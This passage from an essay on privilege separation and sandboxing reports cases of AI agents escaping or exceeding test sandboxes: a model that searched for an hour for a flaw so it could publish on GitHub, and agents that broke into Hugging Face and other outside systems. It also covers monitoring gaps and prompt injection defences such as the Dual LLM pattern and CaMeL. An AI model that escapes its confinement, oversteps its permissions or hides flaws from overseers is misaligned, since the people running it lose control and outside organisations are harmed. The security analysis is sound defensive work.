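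Spectre can leak data even when every compartment is free of bugs, so nobody can judge such leaks by which compartment a flaw was in. The leak gives an attacker information rather than control, but a stolen password or key can soon provide control too.

### Independent and shared failures

Designers put barriers one behind another so that an attacker has to defeat them all. Suppose a system has two barriers, each of which fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If one flaw defeats both barriers, up to 10% get through, as many as would get through one barrier alone.

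Real systems are usually somewhere in between. Let c be the share of all attacks that use a flaw common to both barriers, and suppose that the other failures are independent. The share of attacks that get through both is then

c + (0.1 − c)² / (1 − c).

| Attacks that use a shared flaw | Attacks that get through both barriers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

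Even if only one attack in 100 uses a flaw that both barriers share, the proportion of attacks that get past both nearly doubles, to 1.8%. A third barrier with the same flaw would reduce it to about 1.1%, but adding more such barriers could never bring it below 1%.

The barriers in the 2025 attack through the Mali graphics library were close to independent. Different organisations wrote Chrome's renderer, the Mali library and the Linux kernel, and the attackers needed a flaw in each, so fixing any one would have stopped the attack. The Qualcomm attack also needed three flaws, but Qualcomm wrote both the graphics library and the driver, so those two barriers are less clearly independent. Google Project Zero (2026) built a similar attack to test the defences of Google's Pixel 9 phone. Two of its researchers found a flaw in an audio decoder, and a third found one in a driver that the decoder's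 sandbox could reach.

A kernel flaw that a renderer can reach directly is close to a single point of failure shared by all processes. The kernel maintains the page tables for every process, so an attacker who controls it has defeated all the barriers between processes at once, no matter how many processes the browser is split into.

Shared dependencies also weaken the protection people get from using different products. Chrome and Firefox had similar Windows flaws in early 2025, so switching from one to the other would still have left someone with a similar flaw. The image flaw in BLASTPASS affected both Chrome and iPhones because Google and Apple used code from the same image library.

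Two barriers can fail against the same attacker even when they share no code. An attacker who gets through the first is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to get through the second. If each barrier fails against 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the second barrier instead fails against half of the attacks that get through the first, 5% succeed. The same applies to paired AI models, since a model capable enough to get around one safeguard may also be better than most at deceiving the model that checks it.

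Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Apple's engineers slowed repeated attempts on BlastDoor by making the phone wait twice as long after each crash before restarting it, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would now take between several hours and half a day, instead of a few minutes.

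## What stronger attackers did to existing boundaries

Few people have the skill to find flaws in a well-separated program, and their time is expensive, so a boundary could last for years because nobody skilled had examined the right piece of code. In 2026 the developers of Firefox and Chrome used AI models to search their browsers for flaws, and within months they fixed more security bugs than they used to fix in a year. That summer, AI agents under test reached outside organisations' real computer systems. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that nobody can calculate in advance how long an attacker will need to find a mistake, and these events show how much that time depends on the attacker.

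### Mozilla's search for sandbox escapes

Anthropic examined Firefox with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), the company sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, and 22 of the bugs were security flaws. Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system, which could use different models, and began by looking for sandbox escapes. They ran many copies of the model at once, each in its own virtual machine, and assigned each copy to find a bug in one particular file and write a test case that triggered it. In earlier experiments, Mozilla had asked models such as GPT-4 only to read the code, and their reports included too many false alarms. With test cases, the system could discard any suspected bug that it failed to reproduce.

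The search for escapes started from the assumption that an attacker already controlled a process that displays web pages. The model could rewrite Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code ran only in that sandboxed process. It could therefore send the privileged parent process any message a real attacker could send, but it could not weaken the parent. Mozilla applies similar rules in its bug bounty program. Because the rules grant the attacker the first half of an exploit chain, any successful escape shows a flaw in the boundary itself.

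Mozilla later got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released to only a handful of organisations. According to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), an early version of the model found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It rated another 80 moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 low.

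In 2025 Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same search system | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

AI models in Mozilla's own system account for about four fifths of the total. The outside reports alone outnumbered the fixes in a normal month, and some of the outside researchers may also have used AI.

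Mozilla credits both the newer model and improvements to its search system for the increase from 22 flaws found with the older model to 271 with the newer one, so this 12-fold increase does not measure the difference between the models alone. The older model had already found many sandbox escapes with the improved system before the newer one arrived.

Not all 271 bugs are holes in the sandbox, either. Of the twelve that Mozilla described publicly, five, including the message and wallpaper bugs discussed earlier, would help an attacker who had taken over one compartment reach code that is more trusted. Most of the others were in the code that handles web pages, including a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Mozilla calls its choice of the twelve somewhat arbitrary, so the proportion may differ among the rest.

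The search also showed that one earlier defence worked. JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, and outside researchers had reported several escapes that worked by corrupting prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla's developers made the prototypes unchangeable by default instead of repairing the escapes one at a time. This removed the cause, unlike many of the repairs to Java's sandbox. In the logs of the 2026 search, the developers saw models built after the change try many times to corrupt prototypes and fail.

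### Why a bug is not a working attack

Mozilla generally rates a bug by the way the program crashes. If Firefox uses memory after releasing it, for example, the engineers assume that somebody could exploit the error with enough effort, and they fix it without trying to build an attack. This saves time and avoids underrating a dangerous bug, but it means that a count of 180 high-rated bugs doesn't show how many ways there are to take over a computer. The word "zero-days" in the title of the Schneier post is also misleading if it suggests flaws that attackers had already used, like the 90 that Google's threat analysts counted in 2025.

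To turn a crash into an attack, an attacker has to control what the program does after the error. Qualys achieved only partial control with OpenSSH's double free. In Firefox, an attacker who compromises the code that draws pages usually also needs a sandbox escape.

This makes sandbox escapes especially valuable to both attackers and defenders. If a browser has 20 usable flaws in its page-drawing code and five usable escapes, an attacker can combine them in 100 ways. Repairing 15 of the page-drawing flaws leaves 25 combinations, while repairing the five escapes leaves none. Mozilla says fuzzing is poor at finding escapes, which is why a better method could turn up so many that people had missed.

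### Thirteen years in Chrome

Google's browser security team built a similar system in early 2026, using the company's Gemini models. *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the system found a sandbox escape more than 13 years old. It was a confused deputy flaw: a compromised renderer could trick the browser process into reading files on the user's disk. The browser process had blocked a roughly similar attempt in 2008, but another route was open by about 2013.

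An ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed the flaw, because a browser process that opens the wrong file does not crash. Recognising the mistake requires understanding what each process should be allowed to request.

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. The total covers security bugs of every kind, and Google did not say how many affected the sandbox. The increase therefore indicates how much more thoroughly Google searched, but it is weak evidence of how many holes the sandbox had. The 13-year-old escape is better evidence, although it is only one flaw.

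### Weaker boundaries and faster repairs

One reading of these figures is that the boundaries were always weaker than people believed. The flaws were there while users relied on the sandbox, and earlier counts were low partly because no one could search very much. Mozilla's engineers wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, which supports this reading. If so, some of the browser's safety came from a shortage of elite researchers, and that protection disappears once a capable model can do the same work.

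The developers interpret this differently. Google argues that a rise in bugs found and fixed "is not a sign of failure", because each fix takes a foothold away from attackers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Browser developers do have some advantages. They received the strongest model before most attackers could use it, and they can scan new code before releasing it. Google blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities this way in May.

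But finding them all is hard. If a browser has 20 sandbox escapes and the developers have a 95% chance of finding each, they will find all 20 only 36% of the time. Mozilla fixed at least two more sandbox escapes in Firefox 153 in July (Mozilla, 2026) and another, which a researcher known as crixer had reported, in Firefox 154 in August (Mozilla, 2026). Some of these flaws may have been in new code, so they do not refute Holley, but they show that the April repairs had not fixed every escape, as Mozilla had acknowledged in May.

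Fixes also create a temporary risk because Chrome's source code is public. An attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw, and use it against people who have not yet updated. A fix typically takes weeks to reach most users, who then have to restart the browser. Google is trying to shorten the delay with two security updates a week.

The first reading seems right about the past. The second is plausible for the future of Firefox and Chrome, if their developers keep searching for vulnerabilities with models at least as good as the attackers'. It is much less plausible for software whose maintainers lack the money or staff to do so, since attackers can search that software too.

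### One sandbox, two results

In the browser figures, the effect of a stronger model is mixed with that of better search tools. A smaller case comes closer to isolating the model's effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model's task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal chat system, but the contest's instructions were to publish on the code-sharing site GitHub.

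The sandbox was supposed to prevent any outside posting. Earlier models had run into this limit and given up on publishing. The new model searched for a way out for about an hour, found a flaw and published its entry. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea and later used it.

Before that test, the sandbox appeared to work, but this depended on models stopping when something blocked them. OpenAI attributes the escape mainly to the new model's persistence. An attacker that never tires can make many more attempts than a person would. This is a single case, and the new model may also have been more skilled, but it shows that a sandbox with no previous escapes can fail even if nothing about it has changed.

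### When agents reached real systems

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed more serious incidents. They were OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. All three had been measuring how well AI agents can attack computer systems, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards in order to do so. The incidents had different causes:

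| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got internet access | Previously unknown flaws | A setup error | The testers allowed it |
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the main attack | Four incidents in seven runs | 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs |
| Records reviewed | About 1,300 transcripts, by outside reviewers | 141,006 runs, later about 481 million transcripts | 122 runs |
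| Delay before the testers knew | About nine days | Up to seven months | Up to three days |

Only OpenAI's case was a sandbox escape through previously unknown flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could contact a service that supplied software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The flaws were in that service's software, which came from another company. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

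OpenAI had repaired part of this boundary days earlier. After heavy activity by agents knocked out the package service on 4 July, the security team closed one known route and rebuilt the service. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through other flaws. This is some evidence that fast repairs will not be enough, but it is weak because the people making the repairs did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

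Persistence mattered here as well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another over a channel they were not supposed to have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. A sandbox's record therefore depends on both how capable the confined model is and how often it tries to get out.

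In Anthropic's case, the models did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside company that built the tests had left internet access open, although the models' instructions said they had none. The models used only basic techniques against the real organisations they reached. The incidents are evidence about how people set up sandboxes, but they do not show how well a correctly closed one would have held.

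Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they had been reckless about possible harm.

AISI's testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The agents used a permission they already had for purposes nobody intended, much as a compromised compartment can misuse the requests its interface allows. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, so the same permission was much riskier with Mythos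 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

### How late people noticed

An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on the 17th to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI had an internal alert on the 19th and realised on the 20th that its own agents were responsible.

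OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened, so this estimate has the same weakness as the studies that applied new software designs to old flaws. OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the unauthorised channel, but they reviewed only the week from 7 to 13 July.

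Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The failure rate was six runs out of 141,006, but the review had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, gave 9.2 million of them a closer automated review, and found no other incidents as serious. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

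AISI was much faster. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Still, no monitor on the affected tests at any of the three organisations stopped the agents before they reached outside systems. Chromium's developers can examine a flaw in the browser process to work out what an attacker could have done with it, but the organisations testing AI agents had to find out from logs what the agents had already done, and Anthropic at first overlooked part of the record.

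### Testing a sandbox with the model it will hold

Some outside experts thought the incidents were preventable. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Axios (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*) that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its own incidents.

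Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that if OpenAI expected its agent to be powerful, it could have had the agent look for flaws in the sandbox before putting it inside. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Such a check would almost certainly have exposed the open internet connection in Anthropic's case. It might also have exposed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's case, but OpenAI's agents found those over weeks and many runs, so a short check could easily have missed them.

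Mozilla's search worked in a similar way, but Mozilla had no reason to doubt that the model would report what it found. Overseers of an untrusted model cannot assume this, because a model that wanted to escape later could hide a flaw. A failed escape attempt is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is secure, and even a genuine failure is little evidence that it would hold against the next, more capable model. Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found several setup errors but no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach outside systems. That is reassuring about the tested models to the extent that the automated monitors would have noticed an escape.

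## The cost of building and maintaining separation

Mozilla and Google can pay people to search their browsers' sandboxes for flaws, but the developers of most programs have never built a sandbox. Dividing a program takes skilled work at the start, usually makes the program somewhat slower or uses some more memory, and makes every later change more work.

### How few programs are separated

Lefeuvre and colleagues drew most of their 61 deployed programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. They found candidates by searching for keywords in the source code of 1,520 applications, each with more than 1,000 recorded installations. Fewer than 56 of these applications (under 4%) were separated.

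Security specialists or academics wrote at least eight of the 13 kinds of program in the collection. More than 40 of the programs come from OpenBSD, whose developers also write OpenSSH, so the collection largely reflects the habits of one unusually security-conscious project. Nearly all the programs have only two or three compartments. Programmers chose the boundaries and maintain them by hand, with one partial exception, Firefox's use of RLBox to confine libraries. Researchers have built tools that divide programs automatically according to which code uses which data, but if untrusted code already handles a secret, such a tool may leave both in the same compartment.

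Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, asked a broader question: how many programs restrict themselves at all, whether or not they are split? They downloaded the source code of nearly every package in four operating systems and searched the C and C++ files for calls to the systems' sandboxing functions. They also checked which processes were using those functions just after each system started:

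| System | Packages | Packages that call sandboxing functions | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Even these low figures may overstate adoption in Debian, because 97 of the 406 packages counted there are versions of Firefox. But many more packages, from 17% in Debian to 45% in FreeBSD, depend on one that restricts itself, though this may protect only a small part of what they do. For example, one terminal program counts only because it depends on OpenSSH through a chain of other packages.

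The OpenBSD row is the most informative because it shows that difficult tools cannot be the whole explanation for low adoption. OpenBSD's own developers restrict nearly everything that runs at start-up, but the package count excludes that software. The people who write and adapt the packages have the same simple tools and rarely use them.

### Redesigning the code

OpenSSH's programmers had to change only about 2% of their existing lines to separate privileges. Chrome's developers had a much harder job limiting each renderer to one website's data. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the project took five years and that about 350 people added or altered about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files, with 20 of them making 72% of the changes.

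Most of the difficulty came from frames, the areas where a web page displays content from other websites. Chrome's page-drawing engine was built to reach every frame of a page in its own memory. Once frames from different sites were in different processes, even searching a page for a word became complicated. The browser process now has to collect partial results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another. Printing, screen readers and developer tools needed similar changes. Mozilla's engineers began an equivalent project for Firefox in April 2018 and were starting to release it three years later, The Hacker News (2021) reported.

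The way a program is already divided can also make it harder to adopt a newer method. Nearly all the programs that Lefeuvre and colleagues studied rely on separate processes, and most create them by forking. Newer hardware can isolate compartments within a single process and switch between them much faster. To use it, programmers would first have to work out which data each compartment needs and copy that data explicitly, because a fork would no longer copy everything.

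### Slower operation

The time a boundary adds is roughly the number of crossings multiplied by the time each one takes. OpenSSH's monitor handles few requests per login, so the delay is too small to notice. A program may call graphics code hundreds or thousands of times a second, so a boundary there can add much more delay.

Early versions of Windows NT kept the code that draws windows in a separate process outside the kernel. In version 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved it into the kernel. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* attributes the move to the time needed to pass a request to the separate process, which was 60 to 70 microseconds on a processor of that era, compared with 4 or 5 for a call into the kernel. At 10,000 requests a second, passing them to the separate process would use about 65% of the processor's time, while calls into the kernel would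 use about 4.5%. Microsoft's engineers had already tried sending drawing requests in batches to make fewer calls to the separate process.

After the move, PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20% faster. Microsoft did not expect the system overall to run faster, because other new features would use up much of the gain.

Microsoft also maintained that the change would not make Windows less reliable or less secure. It argued that a crash in the old graphics process already shut down the whole system, so isolating the process had achieved little. That is a fair point about accidental crashes, but it doesn't cover attacks. Microsoft acknowledged in the white paper that graphics code could now write to other parts of the kernel's memory, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in that code could too. Even on crashes, Microsoft's later experience was mixed. Its *Windows Vista Display Driver Model*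 describes display drivers, which ran entirely in the kernel in Windows XP, as a potential major source of instability.

Site Isolation shows what a boundary costs on more recent machines. In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, one with the feature and one without:

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
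| Memory used by the whole browser, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page shows its first content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing Back or Forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

The overhead would have been higher without careful engineering. Chrome lets frames from the same site share a process, and it keeps a spare process ready so that a new page doesn't have to wait for one to start. These measures help less with a single complicated page. One page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory than before.

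Separation also let Chrome's developers remove defences that browser makers had added after the discovery of Spectre. These defences slowed some scripts by up to 15% and disabled precise timing functions that some web applications needed. Chrome could do without them because other sites' data was now in other processes. The net overhead on desktop computers was therefore smaller than the memory figures suggest, but on phones it was still too high for full protection. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates every site on desktop computers, but on Android it isolates only the sites that users log into.

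### Seven developers and a short program

A developer who wants to restrict a program has to decide what it may do, even if the program isn't split. On Linux this often means writing a filter for seccomp, the kernel feature that blocks system calls. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers who had used seccomp before. Each had an hour to restrict a 115-line program that checks whether a remote server is reachable and logs the result.

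Six of the developers produced a working filter, and no two were the same. The shortest permitted nine system calls and the longest 27. The shortest left out a call the program makes to exit after an error. Two developers ran the program, recorded every call it made, and permitted them all, including 15 that it needed only while starting up or not at all. One of those 15 calls starts other programs, so an attacker who took over the process could have used it to run more software.

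The researchers also asked about a stricter design, in which the program opens its files and connections first, then gives up the power to open more before starting its main work. None of the developers had done this. One said, "I don't want to modify my entire program", and another liked the idea but had not considered it before. Several avoided detailed rules because any later change to the program might break them.

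A sample of seven is too small to show how common such mistakes are, as Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge. But the participants had rare experience and were paid well to work on a tiny program. Most developers would probably find a large program harder.

OpenBSD offers a simpler method called Pledge, in which a programmer names broad groups of operations, sometimes in a single line. Pledge is less precise, since the most common group permits 69 system calls. In their earlier study, Alhindi and Hallett found that gmid, a small server, needed 549 lines of code for seccomp but only 96 for Pledge and a companion tool that restricts file access. Another program's developer used seccomp to permit exactly the same 69 calls as Pledge, which gave up the precision that seccomp is supposed to offer.

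### Policies that break when a library changes

A program usually makes system calls through a library. When a program asks the C library to pause it for a second, for example, the library chooses which system call to use. If the library's maintainers later switch to a different call, a filter can block it even though nobody has changed the program.

This happened to OpenSSH in November 2019, after a change to glibc, the C library used by most versions of Linux. jjelen (2019) reported in *Unbreak seccomp filter with latest glibc* that nobody could log in to the latest Fedora systems because the filter was killing OpenSSH's unprivileged child process. Tucker (2019) added a six-line repair in *seccomp* about 20 minutes after the report. Two weeks later, jjelen (2019) pointed out in *Update seccomp filter on ARM to match current glibc* that ARM computers use a slightly different call and needed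 their own repair. The following January, Debian's package needed a further patch because of an OpenSSL update, according to Watson (2020) in *openssh (1:8.1p1-5)*.

Three years later, *net-misc/openssh-9.1_p1* (jussi, 2022) reported a similar fault, in which a server stopped accepting connections after a glibc upgrade, this time because the filter did not permit a call that writes several pieces of data at once. Gentoo, the Linux distribution involved, added a fix a month later.

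Some people respond by turning the protection off. *package/openssh*, a patch for the Buildroot tool, which builds Linux systems for small devices, added an option to leave out OpenSSH's sandbox. The problem was that OpenSSH's filter killed the process when glibc tried a new system call. If the filter had returned a refusal instead, glibc would have used an older call.

Each repair was small, but somebody had to notice the fault first, and a login server that rejects everyone can lock administrators out of their own machines. Users complain at once about a filter that is too strict, while one that is too loose causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it, so maintainers probably make filters more permissive over the years.

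### Rechecking the boundary

Every new feature can create another way across a boundary. Site Isolation's developers were still finding ways around it after it was in use. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* reports that Oskov, one of the developers, said they had recently fixed bypasses in the browser's payment feature, its WebSocket connections and several other places.

A change to one part of a program can also make unchanged code elsewhere dangerous. OpenSMTPD's faulty address check did no harm for four years, until the developers rewrote the mail delivery code. A programmer who reviews only the edited lines will easily miss such problems. Google now has AI models examine proposed changes to Chrome for them. It also encourages developers to write files describing each component's trust boundaries, for the models to check changes against.

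Few projects have anything comparable. Lefeuvre and colleagues say that programmers still lack tools to keep a boundary safe as a program develops, and that designing and maintaining one is an art learned by trial and error. Outside libraries add to the work. Chrome depends on more than 2,300 of them, and Google has begun to update them all automatically. This should bring security fixes sooner, but an update can also break a working policy, as OpenSSH's experience with glibc shows.

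### Chrome's Rule of Two

Chrome's developers have a rule for deciding when new code needs a sandbox. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, lists three properties and permits a piece of code to have at most two of them:

- It handles untrustworthy input, such as a picture from an unknown website.
- Its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++, in which a mistake can corrupt the program's memory.
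- It runs with high privilege, as the browser process does.

Chrome's security team will generally reject a feature that has all three. Suppose a developer wants to add a C++ decoder for a new picture format. The developer can run the decoder in a sandboxed process that returns plain pixels to the browser process, rewrite it in a memory-safe language, or restrict it to pictures that come with cryptographic proof that they are from a trusted company.

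The rule reflects the kinds of bug that Chrome had. As of March 2019, all but about five of its 130 publicly known critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. A language that prevents such errors removes most of the reason for the sandbox. Rust prevents them largely by having its compiler reject code that might misuse memory. Chromium's developers have replaced their C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one in Rust, and they let it read untrusted data inside the browser process. This avoids an extra process, a new set of messages and a policy to maintain.

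Google wants to write more of Chrome in Rust so that less of it needs a sandbox. Its Chrome team wrote in July 2026 that even C++ code with many added safety checks needs a sandbox that slows it down, whereas new Rust components could do complex work in the browser process at full speed. The team plans to start with code that has a bad security record, such as picture decoders and font software. But most of Chromium is still in C++, and the rule has known exceptions. One that Chromium lists is the networking process on Windows, which handles a great deal of untrusted data in C++ and has no sandbox by default.

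Rust is not a full substitute for separation. Programmers can suspend some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", and Chromium requires experts to review these. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. The 13-year-old flaw that let a renderer trick Chrome's browser process into reading files could have occurred in any language, and so could the one in OpenSMTPD. A sandbox can limit the harm from such errors and from a library that someone has tampered with. Going without a sandbox therefore seems reasonable for a small Rust parser with a narrow job, but riskier for a large Rust component that makes access decisions.

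### Can ordinary developers afford it?

The adoption figures suggest that most developers find separation too demanding or not worth the trouble. This includes specialists who write cryptography libraries. Researchers have argued for years that these libraries should isolate their secret keys, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found no workable version of this isolation in any leading library.

But the same survey contains the best evidence that programmers can add separation to an old program with many users. Among the separated programs, more were converted later than were designed with separation from the start. The converted ones include OpenSSH, Firefox and V8, the engine that runs scripts in Chrome. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that conversion is realistic "with skills and time".

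Most developers are short of both, though. A survey of finished programs also leaves out conversions that people abandoned, so it cannot show how often attempts succeed. Because OpenBSD's developers did so many of the conversions, the list is better evidence of what a determined group of experts can do than of what a typical team would manage.

The work of building and maintaining separation matters less if one group does it for many others. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend concentrating on shared libraries, which their maintainers could design so that programs can use them without trusting them. Alhindi and Hallett point to Deno, a system for running JavaScript that gives a program no access to files or the network until its developer asks for it. Developers still have to think about permissions, but Deno provides the sandbox.

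AI may also reduce the labour. Google expects it to speed up rewriting projects that would otherwise have taken years or never happened. In an early attempt, one developer in the seccomp study asked ChatGPT to write the filter. The filter permitted too much. It also stopped the program after only a few checks of the server, because the recording of system calls that the developer had supplied ended before the program first renamed its log file. He took longer than anyone else who finished. Today's models are far more capable and could find the renaming step by reading the code, but somebody would still have to decide which abilities the program should keep.

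## Privilege separation inside applications built on language models

Programmers now build applications in which a language model reads emails, web pages and files and then acts through tools, which are functions that do things such as send a message or make a payment. If one model does all of this, the same part of the application handles data from strangers and holds the privileges. OpenSSH's server had this weakness before its redesign.

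In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's other messages, and an assistant that obeys is a confused deputy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to applications joining the user's request and the outside text into a single input. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that input and treat the rest only as information.

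Leading models resist most of these attacks but not all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks, some of which succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Privilege separation limits what an attacker can do after fooling a model.

### Two models and a controller

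The programmer Simon Willison proposed such a split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could turn hostile at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them.

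Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends a request for the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a label such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model issues that command. Instructions in the email cannot trigger a tool, because the only model that can use tools never receives them. Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller can pass the quarantined model's answer itself to the privileged model if the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it does.

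Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would remove its protection. An attacker could also use a summary to try to persuade the user to do something harmful.

He later learned of another gap in the pattern. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an application that answers an email and has access to private notes. An attacker cannot make the application call any extra tool, but can get the quarantined model to copy the notes into the reply, which the application then sends as planned.

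### How CaMeL follows the data

Debenedetti and colleagues, in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, addressed this gap with a system called CaMeL. It keeps the two models and also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model sees this request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
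2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. It fetches the email and tags it with its source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, whose answer must have the form of an email address. Because the answer came from the email, it gets the email's tag too.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies recognise the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

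Suppose an attacker wrote the email and gets the quarantined model to return their own address. The answer has the right form and the plan is unchanged, so the original two-model pattern would send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from an email, so it does not send the reminder without approval.

The interpreter does the job of OpenSSH's monitor. It operates the tools and applies rules to tags to decide which requests to carry out. No model judges whether the email is malicious or the action is safe, unlike in paired-model oversight, where a weaker model judges a stronger one.

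The two models also differ in what they read, not in how much anyone trusts their character. The experiments in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for both roles. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested a smaller model for the quarantined role, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. The smaller model could run on the user's own computer, so the company that runs the larger model would not see the email's contents.

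### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. Pairing the tasks with attacks gives 949 test cases. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list these results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
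| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

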